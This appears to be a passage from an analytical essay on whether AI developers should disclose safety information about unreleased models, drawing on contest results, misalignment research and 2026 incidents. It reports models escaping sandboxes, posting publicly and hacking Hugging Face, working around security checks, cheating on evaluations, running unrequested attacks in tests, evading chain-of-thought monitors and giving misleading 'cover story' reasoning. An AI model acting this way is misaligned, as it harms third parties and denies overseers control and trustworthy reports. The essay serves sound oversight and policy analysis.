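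OpenAI's researchers disclosed little about the model's behaviour. Wei had already posted that the model "knew" it had no correct solution to problem 6, and in the interview Sheryl Hsu added that it replied "no answer" even after the team had used a lot of computation on the problem. Brown said that earlier reasoning models had tended to give professors convincing but wrong answers, and that this one admitted ignorance "at least more frequently". That is a good sign about honesty in mathematics, but an alignment assessment would have covered many more situations.

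The long thinking time probably did not prevent OpenAI from testing the model. Brown said in the interview that evaluation will become a bottleneck once models think for weeks, because each test will then take weeks. At an hour and a half per run, he said, it was "no big deal". He was talking about capability tests. The same reasoning applies to questions about biology or hacking, though a large set of them would require a lot of computation.

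OpenAI published GPT-5's system card when it released the model in early August, nearly six weeks before the programming contest result. The card covers the model that wrote most of the accepted solutions, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one for the experimental model that chose the submissions. The Decoder reported that the experimental model had also competed at the mathematics olympiad two months earlier. If so, OpenAI had used it publicly in at least two competitions without a safety document.

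### Later products and their cards

Google said on 1 August that its Deep Think product was a variation of the olympiad model, so the first related model card came 0.4 months after the olympiad announcement. That card was already a month and a half old at the time of the September result. In September, Lin and Cheng promised that innovations from both contests would go into future versions of Deep Think, but they didn't name a version or a date. Google DeepMind published a Frontier Safety Framework report on the next-generation Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, about four months after the olympiad. However, Gemini 3 Pro is a different model from Deep Think, which the September promise concerned.

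OpenAI's olympiad model is harder to trace to a released product. GPT-5 and its system card came out less than three weeks after the olympiad announcement, but the company had said that GPT-5 was unrelated to the olympiad model. Tworek said in July that the breakthrough would come in a later model, and that a public release was possible by the end of the year. On that schedule, the usual card at release would have come up to five and a half months after the announcement. In a later exchange, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*, he wrote that an improved version would be out in the coming months as a general model, but didn't name a product. He said the wait was because public releases now need a high "level of polish".

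OpenAI does not seem to have said since then which release, if any, fulfilled this promise. Readers therefore can't tell which card to check for the contest model, or calculate the time between the contest result and the card. A later OpenAI model may well use the same techniques, since the team said from the start that it meant to reuse them. But a reader of that model's card could not tell which of its test results, if any, apply to the system that won in July.

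### Who asked for the missing information

The information critics asked for in July was almost all scientific. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, called the result impressive but had questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* lists them: how the architecture differed from earlier models, what each problem had cost, how the company had prepared the training data, and whether the ability would carry over to other sciences. OpenAI had answered none of them when the article appeared. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*, was also concerned with whether the score was genuine, and pointed out that nobody could independently check the model until its release.

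Some online commentators saw a safety problem in OpenAI's clipped proofs. They wondered whether heavy reinforcement learning was making the model's reasoning hard for people to follow, and therefore hard to monitor. Alexander Wei conceded in the Sequoia Capital interview that the style was "a little atrocious" and said the team had not worked much on readability. Brown said they had considered having ChatGPT tidy the proofs but posted the originals "for full transparency". That was the right choice, and it is why outsiders noticed the style. However, the commentators were interpreting the proofs and did not ask OpenAI for test results.

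No public request from that summer for a system card on any of the contest models has come to light, nor has any answer from either company. A few months earlier, journalists had pressed Google about the missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Fortune had faulted OpenAI for publishing the card for Deep Research, its tool for writing long research reports, weeks after launch. Customers were already using both products. The only contest-related document to appear, the Deep Think card, quickly drew attention. The Decoder led its coverage with the card's chemical and biological warning, but overstated Google's conclusion by writing that the model had crossed a "critical threshold" in some areas.

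## What outsiders can infer about an unreleased model's risks

Without safety documents for the 2025 contest models, outsiders could infer the models' risks only from their scores and from published tests of related models. The scores seem alarming, since a system that can write olympiad proofs may also be able to help with a weapon or a cyberattack. But OpenAI and Google had judged the related models safe enough to sell, so those tests seem reassuring. Both inferences have some force, though outsiders could only partly check their premises.

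### From a contest score to danger

Set out in steps, the argument for alarm is this:

1. The contest model is general-purpose.
2. When a model's general reasoning improves, its ability in hazardous fields such as biology and hacking improves too.
3. A gold medal shows a large improvement in general reasoning.
4. So the contest model is probably more dangerous than earlier models.

Step 1 requires less than OpenAI claimed. Even a language model tuned to olympiad problems can usually still answer questions about viruses and write code. Step 1 excludes systems like AlphaProof, which could produce only formal proofs. There is also some evidence that the training method applies broadly. The reinforcement learning system that the olympiad model shared with ChatGPT agent also helped train the AtCoder runner-up, which wrote code for nearly ten hours without a break, according to The Decoder. But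 these were separate models, so the runner-up's skill at programming does not establish that the olympiad model has the same skill.

Step 2 is harder to defend. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models with publicly available weights and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics had not carried their gains over to other fields. The training method made the clearest difference. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred their gains much better than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate worked examples.

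To check this, the team trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model by the two methods on the same mathematics questions. For each test, they divided the change in score by the original score, then averaged these relative gains within each group of tests. Their transfer index is the average gain outside mathematics divided by the average gain in mathematics, times 100. The copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 79.6 on other reasoning tasks, so its relative gain there was about four-fifths of its gain in mathematics. It scored 29.3 on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. The copies trained by imitation got worse at those tasks, so their scores were negative.

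OpenAI and Google both said they had used reinforcement learning, so the index of 79.6 seems to be good evidence for step 2, but a planning test accounts for most of it. Without that test, the same calculation gives about 15. After training on mathematics alone, the model rose from 10.7% to 65.4% on the planning test, from 42.6% to 57.7% on difficult science questions and from 29.7% to 40.6% on coding, but only from 37.6% to 40.2% on medical questions. Huan and colleagues did not test any hazardous field, and their models were far smaller than the contest entrants, but the medical result suggests that better reasoning helps less where a model lacks the facts.

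### What OpenAI's biology classification adds

OpenAI had published relevant evidence on 17 July, two days before its olympiad announcement. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. Fortune reported that this was the first OpenAI product in that class. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold and had classified it as a precaution. Its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and the company reasoned that several small improvements could together be enough for a model to reach it.

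In the tests behind this decision, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, compared ChatGPT agent with o3, a model from the same family. The two did about equally well on tasks where finding and combining many sources was little help. On ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Both models failed the hardest virology questions. The improvement in biology therefore came largely from access to sources, which OpenAI's olympiad model did not have during the contest.

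Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience. But it made mistakes that could waste months of a moderately experienced person's work, and beginners would still need practical skills.

ChatGPT agent showed no comparable advance in hacking. It performed about as well as o3 on more than a hundred security exercises and stayed below OpenAI's High threshold. None of the models tested could complete a simulated attack on a small online retailer unless OpenAI supplied part of the solution. Google's Deep Think product was also uneven. It reached the alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction but did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at machine-learning research. Outsiders could not have predicted either pattern from a single measure of general ability.

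By late 2026 there was stronger evidence that general-purpose models can become dangerous in a specific field. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with modern defences and no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and combined findings from several systems, the kind of long reasoning that contests also reward.

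AISI stressed the limits of this result in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions. The network also had no security staff to respond to an attack, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, the difference between Sol and the Astra models is large, and finding it required a hacking test.

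Step 3 has to allow for Epoch AI's point that the five solved problems were fairly easy. A score that took hours of computation is also weaker evidence about the underlying model than the same score reached in minutes.

The contest score thus gives some reason to expect greater danger, but how much depends heavily on what the reader already believed. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds that a model has a dangerous ability equal the earlier odds multiplied by the probability of such a score from a model with the ability, divided by its probability from a model without it. Suppose a gold medal is twice as likely from a model with the ability. A reader who began at 10% would rise to about 18%, and one who began at 75% would rise to about 86%. They would still disagree, mostly because they started with different estimates.

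ChatGPT agent's classification was probably a better starting point than the gold medal for judging the risks of OpenAI's olympiad model. The two models came from the same training system, and in August OpenAI also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry. An outsider could reasonably have assumed the same of a stronger OpenAI model, at least once it had similar tools. The July evidence gave no reason to assume the same for hacking. The medal was a good reason to test the olympiad model in both areas, but it was a poor guide to what the tests would find.

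### From a released relative to the unreleased model

The argument for calm is that an unreleased model probably behaves like a model the same company has tested and released, since the two often share much of their training data and methods. This is a sensible default, and some of AISI's results support it. In July 2026 the institute published a study of cheating in cybersecurity tests, in which a model took a shortcut or a prohibited action instead of solving the task. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. A prediction for Sol based on GPT-5.5's rate would have been off by only 1.2 percentage points. SecureBio also saw a problem persist from one model to the next. When a biological design tool failed to run, ChatGPT agent wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's, much as o3 had done after similar failures.

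Even if a released model and its unreleased relative misbehave at similar rates, the developer can miss a fault they share when assessing the released one. AISI found that models did not reliably report their cheating when asked and often did not mention it in their chains of thought.

The argument also holds only if the two models are alike in whatever affects risk, and a contest model can differ from a product in several such ways, including test-time compute. AISI has shown that raising the limit on an AI agent's computation changes its measured capability and how difficult a task it can solve. In the network test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so a test that stopped after an hour would probably have recorded a failure. Because OpenAI's olympiad model worked for hours, tests of a product that answers in minutes could easily understate what the olympiad model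 could do. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI acknowledges that its results are a lower bound that longer runs, further training or different supporting software could exceed.

Tool use also affects scores. The literature questions showed how much search could add to a model in o3's family, and SecureBio happened to see the opposite effect. During its tests, ChatGPT agent apparently stopped carrying out long sequences of searches and calculations and began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds. The agent's scores on the questions SecureBio was asking at the time fell below o3's. The product's name had not changed, so readers could not tell from the name which behaviour a score described.

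Developers can also change a model without changing its name. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in August 2026, it kept the July version in its coding product. It labelled the two versions by month and published a new card for the update rather than relying on July's alone, though only a month had passed. OpenAI's olympiad model differed more from ChatGPT agent, which had an older base model, than the two Sol versions differed from each other.

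An experimental model may not have had the safety training that teaches a product to refuse dangerous requests. A team working on mathematical proofs has little reason to add this training early, and OpenAI has not said whether the olympiad model had it. If it didn't, the refusal rates in a related product's system card would not apply, although the scores for dangerous capability might still be informative.

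### How narrow training can change behaviour broadly

Further training is the most troubling difference, because it can change behaviour seemingly unrelated to the training task. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer containing insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment.

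Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated and extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and wrote a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer, then asked every copy 44 unrelated questions and counted the answers that showed an intention to harm or control people, or that encouraged illegal or unethical acts.

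In every field, copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, while copies trained on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones. One copy, trained only on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, the method that produced the contest models. The team trained o3-mini, a small reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model received only scores, with no examples to copy, yet the misalignment spread to unrelated questions. It was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. This matters for an experimental model that may have had a lot of reinforcement learning and little safety training. However, safety training made no meaningful difference in the GPT-4o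 experiments, which used imitation.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o by separating the model's internal activity into about two million features and comparing them before and after training. One feature, which they associated with a "toxic persona", was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned copies reduced the problem. Training on bad car advice seems to have made a general character more active, which then shaped the answers to other questions. The feature's activity sometimes revealed the misalignment before the 44 questions did, but only someone with access to the model's internals could have measured it.

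An outsider who judges a model by the assessment of a related one can be badly misled. A good alignment result for GPT-4o would have been correct before the extra training and badly wrong afterwards. Training can also remove misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. A company could therefore develop a well-behaved model from a badly behaved one and release it, so good results for a later OpenAI product would not show how the July 2025 model had behaved.

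None of this makes it likely that the contest models were misaligned in this way. The experiments deliberately rewarded wrong answers, while a developer preparing for a contest rewards correct ones. Wang and colleagues also tested a closer parallel, in which a model learns to exploit an imperfect grader on real coding tasks. They found no broad misalignment, but deception and sabotage of oversight increased. Graders are most likely to make mistakes on work that is hard to check, such as olympiad proofs, and OpenAI has not made public how well its graders worked.

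Later studies found the effect to be less consistent than the original result suggested. *Activation Oracles* (2025), which is mainly about training language models to explain other models' internal activity, includes six attempts to produce it. The researchers trained two small open models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and encouragement of extreme sports. Only one of the six resulting models became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%, plus or minus 8 points. They attributed the other five results to the ordinary conversations mixed into the training data. Commercial models also train on many ordinary conversations, which may protect them too.

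Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment is broad but varies considerably from question to question. They used the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would produce bad answers after it. This gives some support to the argument for calm, since the earlier model does contain information about the later one. But the prediction requires access to the earlier model's internals and some knowledge of the later training, and outsiders had neither for the contest models.

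### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

Emergent misalignment is mostly a laboratory result. On 28 September 2026, AISI published a comparison of two commercial models from the same company. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of GPT-6 Astra before its public release. AISI asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and recorded whether it attacked targets outside the task. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing Astra did affected a real system. AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block such behaviour, to see what the model would attempt without them.

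Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra carried out a complete, unrequested attack in 29.2% of its runs. Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested less, never did. Anyone who had assumed Astra's rate would match Sol's would have underestimated it by a factor of more than four. The cheating rates of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Sol had been close together, so stability in one behaviour over several models does not rule out a sharp change in a related behaviour in the next.

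The attack rate also depended on the instructions. When AISI stated more plainly that anything not listed was off limits, complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 in the ten scenarios most likely to produce an attack. An assessment of a related model under careful instructions would therefore be a poor guide to how a contest model behaves under loose ones.

Astra was more cautious than its predecessors in one respect. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) notes that Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply to these requests told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

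AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. AISI still thinks Astra could attempt such attacks in real conditions, partly because other AI systems had done so in earlier incidents.

OpenAI, however, says in the Astra card that its alignment evaluations show Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings can be true. Suppose that Sol breaks a rule in 1% of ordinary tasks and Astra in 0.5%, and that one task in a hundred resembles AISI's scenarios. Astra would then break rules in about 0.8% of all tasks and Sol in about 1.1%, even though Astra would break them far more often in the scenarios where the harm could be greatest. A good average for a related model, or even for the unreleased model itself, can hide this kind of failure.

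The card also reports that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their chains of thought, mostly in tests where they were told to try. A developer that relied on such monitors for an older model would have to retest them on the new one. AISI built its scenarios partly from past incidents, and it considers finding failures that no earlier model has shown an urgent and unsolved problem.

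### What a safety case for the released version can claim

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. AISI describes it as an argument about "a particular training or deployment context", so a case for a released model is limited by its context. It can claim that this version, with its tools, compute limits and safeguards, is acceptably safe for the people who may use it. How far that claim extends to a related unreleased model depends on why the released model is supposed to be safe.

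Some safety cases argue that a model is not capable enough to cause serious harm, as OpenAI did for hacking in the ChatGPT agent card. This argument is weak for a contest model, because the developer has just announced that the model is more capable in at least one field. The argument might hold if the developer repeated the hacking tests with the contest model's own tools and computation.

In other safety cases, the developer accepts that the model may be dangerous and relies on safeguards, as OpenAI did for biological risks with ChatGPT agent. Many of these safeguards are part of the product and may be absent when the developer's staff use an experimental model. OpenAI said in 2026 that a model with Astra's hacking ability needs safeguards during development as well as before deployment. A safety case based on a product's safeguards covers internal use only if the developer shows that equivalent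 safeguards operate there.

A safety case can also rely on evidence that the model behaves well. The emergent misalignment experiments and the Astra comparison show why this evidence needs to come from the model itself, or at least from a version with the same training. Results from a related model can help testers decide what to look for, but they cannot establish that an untested model rarely behaves badly.

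Bad safety results from a released model are better evidence about a stronger model from the same family than good results are, because the stronger model may fail tests that the released one passed. If a released model may give serious help with biological weapons, its developer should assume the same of the stronger model until tests show otherwise. That assumption can be wrong, since narrow training can make a model worse outside its speciality, as Huan and colleagues found in models trained by imitation. But the developer can correct the error by running the tests.

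OpenAI's entry in the 2025 programming contest used GPT-5 and an experimental model that chose the submissions. GPT-5's system card could support a claim that GPT-5 was safe enough to offer in ChatGPT, but not the same claim about the experimental model or about the two models working together.

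## The case for disclosure before release

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by the testing organisation METR in January 2025, argues that a powerful model can harm people who never use it, even while only its developer has it. Companies test cars and children's toys before sale because the main danger is to the customer, but METR would treat powerful models more like dangerous pathogens or nuclear technology, where strict security begins long before anyone puts the technology to use. This argument weakens the case for waiting until release to publish a system card.

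Apollo Research, which also tests AI models, published a longer treatment that April. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, write mainly about future systems much more capable than those of the time. The case for disclosure that emerges from the two texts, and from events since, has four premises:

- Developers use unreleased models for real work, or give them access to real systems.
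- Harm to outsiders can follow, through theft of the model, misuse by insiders, actions by the model that nobody wanted, or a sudden acceleration of AI research.
- Outsiders cannot prepare for risks they do not know about.
- A developer that is free to choose will publicise what a model can do before it publicises what can go wrong.

If all four premises are true, someone outside the company should receive safety information before release. The premises do not establish who should receive it or how much they should be told.

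### Work inside the company

Internal deployment can last weeks or months. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Developers spend part of this time on safety tests, so the models did ordinary work for less than the full periods.

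Writing a developer's software may give a model enough access to read the developer's research secrets, run experiments on its computers and change the code that trains or monitors later models. In April 2025 Stix and colleagues acknowledged that there was no public evidence of what permissions companies gave their internal models, and reasoned instead from what such a model would need to be useful.

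A developer could reply that a research model is not deployed at all if it is confined to a sandbox, an environment that cuts it off from outside systems. OpenAI's olympiad model fit this description at least during the contest, when it had no tools or internet access. If OpenAI only ever used the model to write proofs that people then read, it could not act on anything and the first premise is false in its case, though it could still be stolen.

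However, the reply depends on facts that only the developer has, and OpenAI does not appear to have said whether its staff used a model like the olympiad one for daily work. The reply is also weaker for a model that can run code, because a sandbox is a safeguard that can fail. OpenAI's models got out of test environments at least twice in 2026.

### How internal use could harm outsiders

METR points out that a company can end the danger from internal use of a model by no longer using it, but the model's weights remain worth stealing. A thief who copied them could run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. METR concedes that keeping a model secret gives it some protection, which is a fair objection to disclosing a model nobody has heard of. But a company that has announced a gold medal has already revealed that it has something valuable, and a general statement of how it protects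 the weights would make them little more tempting to steal.

Insiders could also misuse a model. An employee with access to a helpful-only version, which does not refuse harmful requests, could do things that a customer could not. Stix and colleagues describe a small group of executives and researchers using an exclusive, highly capable system to gather political power and, in the extreme case, stage a coup. That scenario assumes abilities well beyond anything the 2025 contest models showed. A single employee using an unrestricted model for a cyberattack is easier to imagine. Employers can lower this risk by vetting and monitoring their staff, but Stix and colleagues argue that companies have less reason to perfect safeguards for internal use. Good safeguards attract customers and protect the company's reputation, but inside the company they may mainly hinder work.

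There is better evidence on models acting against their developers' wishes. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether the AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any person's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

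METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risk from AI development. It may well be, but the companies could withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their information, and they could remove or anonymise non-public details. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions and says it noted any removal that was very important to those conclusions. The finding is also about what agents could plausibly have done, and METR did not report that any had done it.

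The remaining danger is that AI speeds up AI research until nobody can keep track of it. Stix and colleagues illustrate this by starting from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which lets a developer train an equally good model a year later with a third of the computation. If AI researchers raise the yearly factor from 3 to 9, the developer makes a normal year's progress in six months, because two threefold gains multiply to nine. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the speed. At three times the speed, efficiency would grow 27-fold in a year and a normal year's progress would take four months.

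The numbers are hypothetical, but they matter for disclosure because each improved model could help build the next, and the company might replace its models faster than its own staff, let alone anyone outside, could test them. A mathematics result is relevant here mainly as a sign of how far a company's internal models are ahead of its products.

### What a warning is good for

Anyone can follow the progress of released models by using them. Stix and colleagues point out that outsiders can't do this with internal models, and that if the gains come from better software, there may be no new data centre to reveal them. Governments would then be planning for the models on sale while more capable ones were already in use.

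METR gives the more everyday example of an image generator without safeguards that can make photorealistic pictures of any scene. People who know that such a generator exists can be suspicious of a shocking photograph, so they are harder to fool.

The example works because being suspicious takes little effort and everyone can do it. The public can't respond so easily to most of the risks in question. An ordinary reader can do nothing with a virology score, so one could reasonably object that publishing it would protect nobody. The people who can act on such information are government agencies, independent testers and the operators of computer systems that a model might attack. The need to prepare is therefore a strong reason to inform these groups but a fairly weak reason to inform everybody.

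METR has another reason for informing the public, which applies even if no one can prepare. A developer that builds a dangerous model in secret exposes people to a risk without their knowledge or consent, and METR thinks those people are entitled to know what the developer is doing to reduce it. This reason is stronger when the risk is larger, since companies of all kinds impose small risks on strangers without asking them. Outsiders could not tell whether the risk from the 2025 contest models was small.

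### The Erdős model

An unreleased OpenAI model provides the clearest test of the argument. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A suitably rescaled grid does better, with n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. As n grows, log log n increases very slowly but without limit, so the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better than this.

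OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's construction can be understood through the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose richer symmetries produce many more differences of length one.

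The result was much better documented than the olympiad medal of 2025. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. OpenAI published an abridged version of the chain of thought and a chart of how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute. It also stressed that this was a general-purpose model, without special training in mathematics, and that its abilities would also be useful in biology, engineering, medicine and AI research itself. When a company advertises a model's usefulness in biology, readers have good reason to ask what its tests for biological risks found. OpenAI mentioned the general challenge of aligning very intelligent systems, but it reported no safety tests of this model and did not say how its staff were using it.

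Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the model had acted outside its limits during internal use, in ways the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

In one case, OpenAI was testing the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found an improvement. It had been told to report results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the competition's rules call for posting them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. After trying for about an hour, the model escaped its sandbox and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions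 to a problem from an evaluation's servers, and worked around a security check that had blocked it.

According to OpenAI, the model's reasoning and its comments to the user both openly described this second attempt. The Indian Express reported that there was no explicit mention of it, but OpenAI's account is the better authority. The difference matters because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch behavior described there.

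OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. Then it restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried and failed to access other employees' computing resources. In another, it issued a command to shut down every process it was allowed to stop on the machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI said it had seen no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed.

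OpenAI disclosed these embarrassing facts candidly and apparently without being forced to, but it provided much less information than a system card would. It did not say how often the failures had occurred, how many people had access or what proportion of the replayed actions the new safeguards caught. It reported no tests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and no outside group had confirmed its judgement of what counts as low severity.

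### Whether the incidents came before the announcement

OpenAI gave no dates for the incidents, but public records show that one of them happened before the May announcement. The model's GitHub posting was number 287 in the speedrun project. In a footnote, OpenAI lists six later records that cite this posting, including those of 2,990 and 2,930 steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), dated 14 May, already gives 2,930 steps as the current record and 2,990 as the best human result. It also credits postings 291 and 294, which came after 287 because GitHub numbers postings in order. So the model must have left its sandbox by 14 May, at least six days before OpenAI announced the Erdős result.

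OpenAI says it "quickly closed" the posting, so some of its staff probably knew about it before 20 May too. They may not yet have worked out how it happened, and the people who wrote the mathematics announcement may not have heard of it.

The public record does not show when the attempt to obtain private solutions happened or when the pause began. Access had been restored for several weeks by 20 July, so the pause probably began in June at the latest, but it could have begun before or after the announcement. The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI advertised the model after the model had broken out of a sandbox at least once, and told the public about this two months later. It does not establish that OpenAI had already withdrawn the model from its own staff when it advertised it.

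The delay is partly defensible. METR compares disclosing dangerous capabilities to disclosing software flaws, which security researchers do not always announce as soon as they find them. A company needs time to understand a failure, and describing it in detail before fixing it could help others reproduce it. These reasons justify withholding the details, but they do not explain why OpenAI could not have said in its May announcement that the model had exceeded its limits in an internal test and that the company was investigating.

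Before anyone at OpenAI explained the posting, other competitors had used its idea in their own entries. They had seen the posting before OpenAI closed it. One competitor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, run by the AI company Prime Intellect, credited the posting in its result. This was harmless and even useful, but it shows that an unreleased model's work can spread beyond its developer within days.

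### The Hugging Face breach

A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the platform to cheat on an evaluation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, or running copies, had been active in the test and about 700 had joined the attack. METR believed they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. In the Axios report *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) attributes the hack to unreleased models.

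If that attribution is right, the breach shows that an unreleased model can harm third parties. Hugging Face was not a customer of the models that attacked it and had not agreed to take part in the test. The models were under evaluation at the time, so a definition of internal deployment that covers only practical work by staff would exclude this case.

It is less certain that disclosure would have helped. The breach was primarily a containment failure, and publishing a document does not strengthen a sandbox. But the timing is uncomfortable for OpenAI. One of its unreleased models had reached a public website from inside a sandbox by mid-May. According to OpenAI's technical report on the breach, the attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI published its account of the earlier incident on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. No public evidence shows that the same model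 was involved in both incidents.

A warning in May might have changed nothing, since Hugging Face already has to defend itself against human hackers. But it could have led Hugging Face to watch for automated activity from AI companies' tests, or to agree with OpenAI on whom to call if it saw any. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. An outsider that knew what to look for might have helped it find out sooner.

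### Why capability tends to come first

In 2025, METR and Apollo Research worried that companies would keep their best models secret. METR wrote of developers announcing models only at release. At Apollo, Stix and colleagues expected competition to make companies hide their progress so that rivals could not learn from it. The contest results and the Erdős proof are cases neither text dwelt on, where a company announces what an unreleased model has achieved but puts off reporting its risks.

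A company has an incentive to publicize a famous problem solved or a gold medal won, which attracts customers, investors and researchers, and to stay silent about a model escaping its sandbox, which attracts questions from regulators and journalists. It can also choose when to announce its results. Before release, the company controls what evidence exists, because nobody else can use the model and find its faults. After release, a company that stays silent about a problem risks having its customers report it.

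Companies do sometimes volunteer bad news. OpenAI did so in July, and leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic have warned publicly about the speed of AI development. But general warnings do less damage to a company than specific ones, and readers can't learn from them which model did what. The fourth premise is best understood as a claim about order. The four contest announcements of 2025 and the Erdős announcement all fit it. These five cases from two companies form a pattern worth taking seriously, but they were selected because the safety information was missing, so they cannot show how common the practice is.

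### What employees told Axios

Employees of AI companies know more about unreleased models than the public does, and some have begun to talk. Mills reported in Axios on 24 November 2026, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. The sources said the models had become difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning or produced misleading "cover story" chains of thought for the people monitoring them. Some feared that executives would put profits before safety.

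Readers cannot check any of this. Worried people are more likely to speak to a journalist, and the report omits how often the models behaved this way and in which tests. But two dozen sources are hard to dismiss as a few disgruntled employees, and the companies did not deny the substance in their on-the-record replies. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson made the first half of METR's argument, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

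Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded that the public should hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK. His demand shows that without regular disclosure, outsiders have to rely on leaks. These come when a source decides to speak, and they cover only what that source saw.

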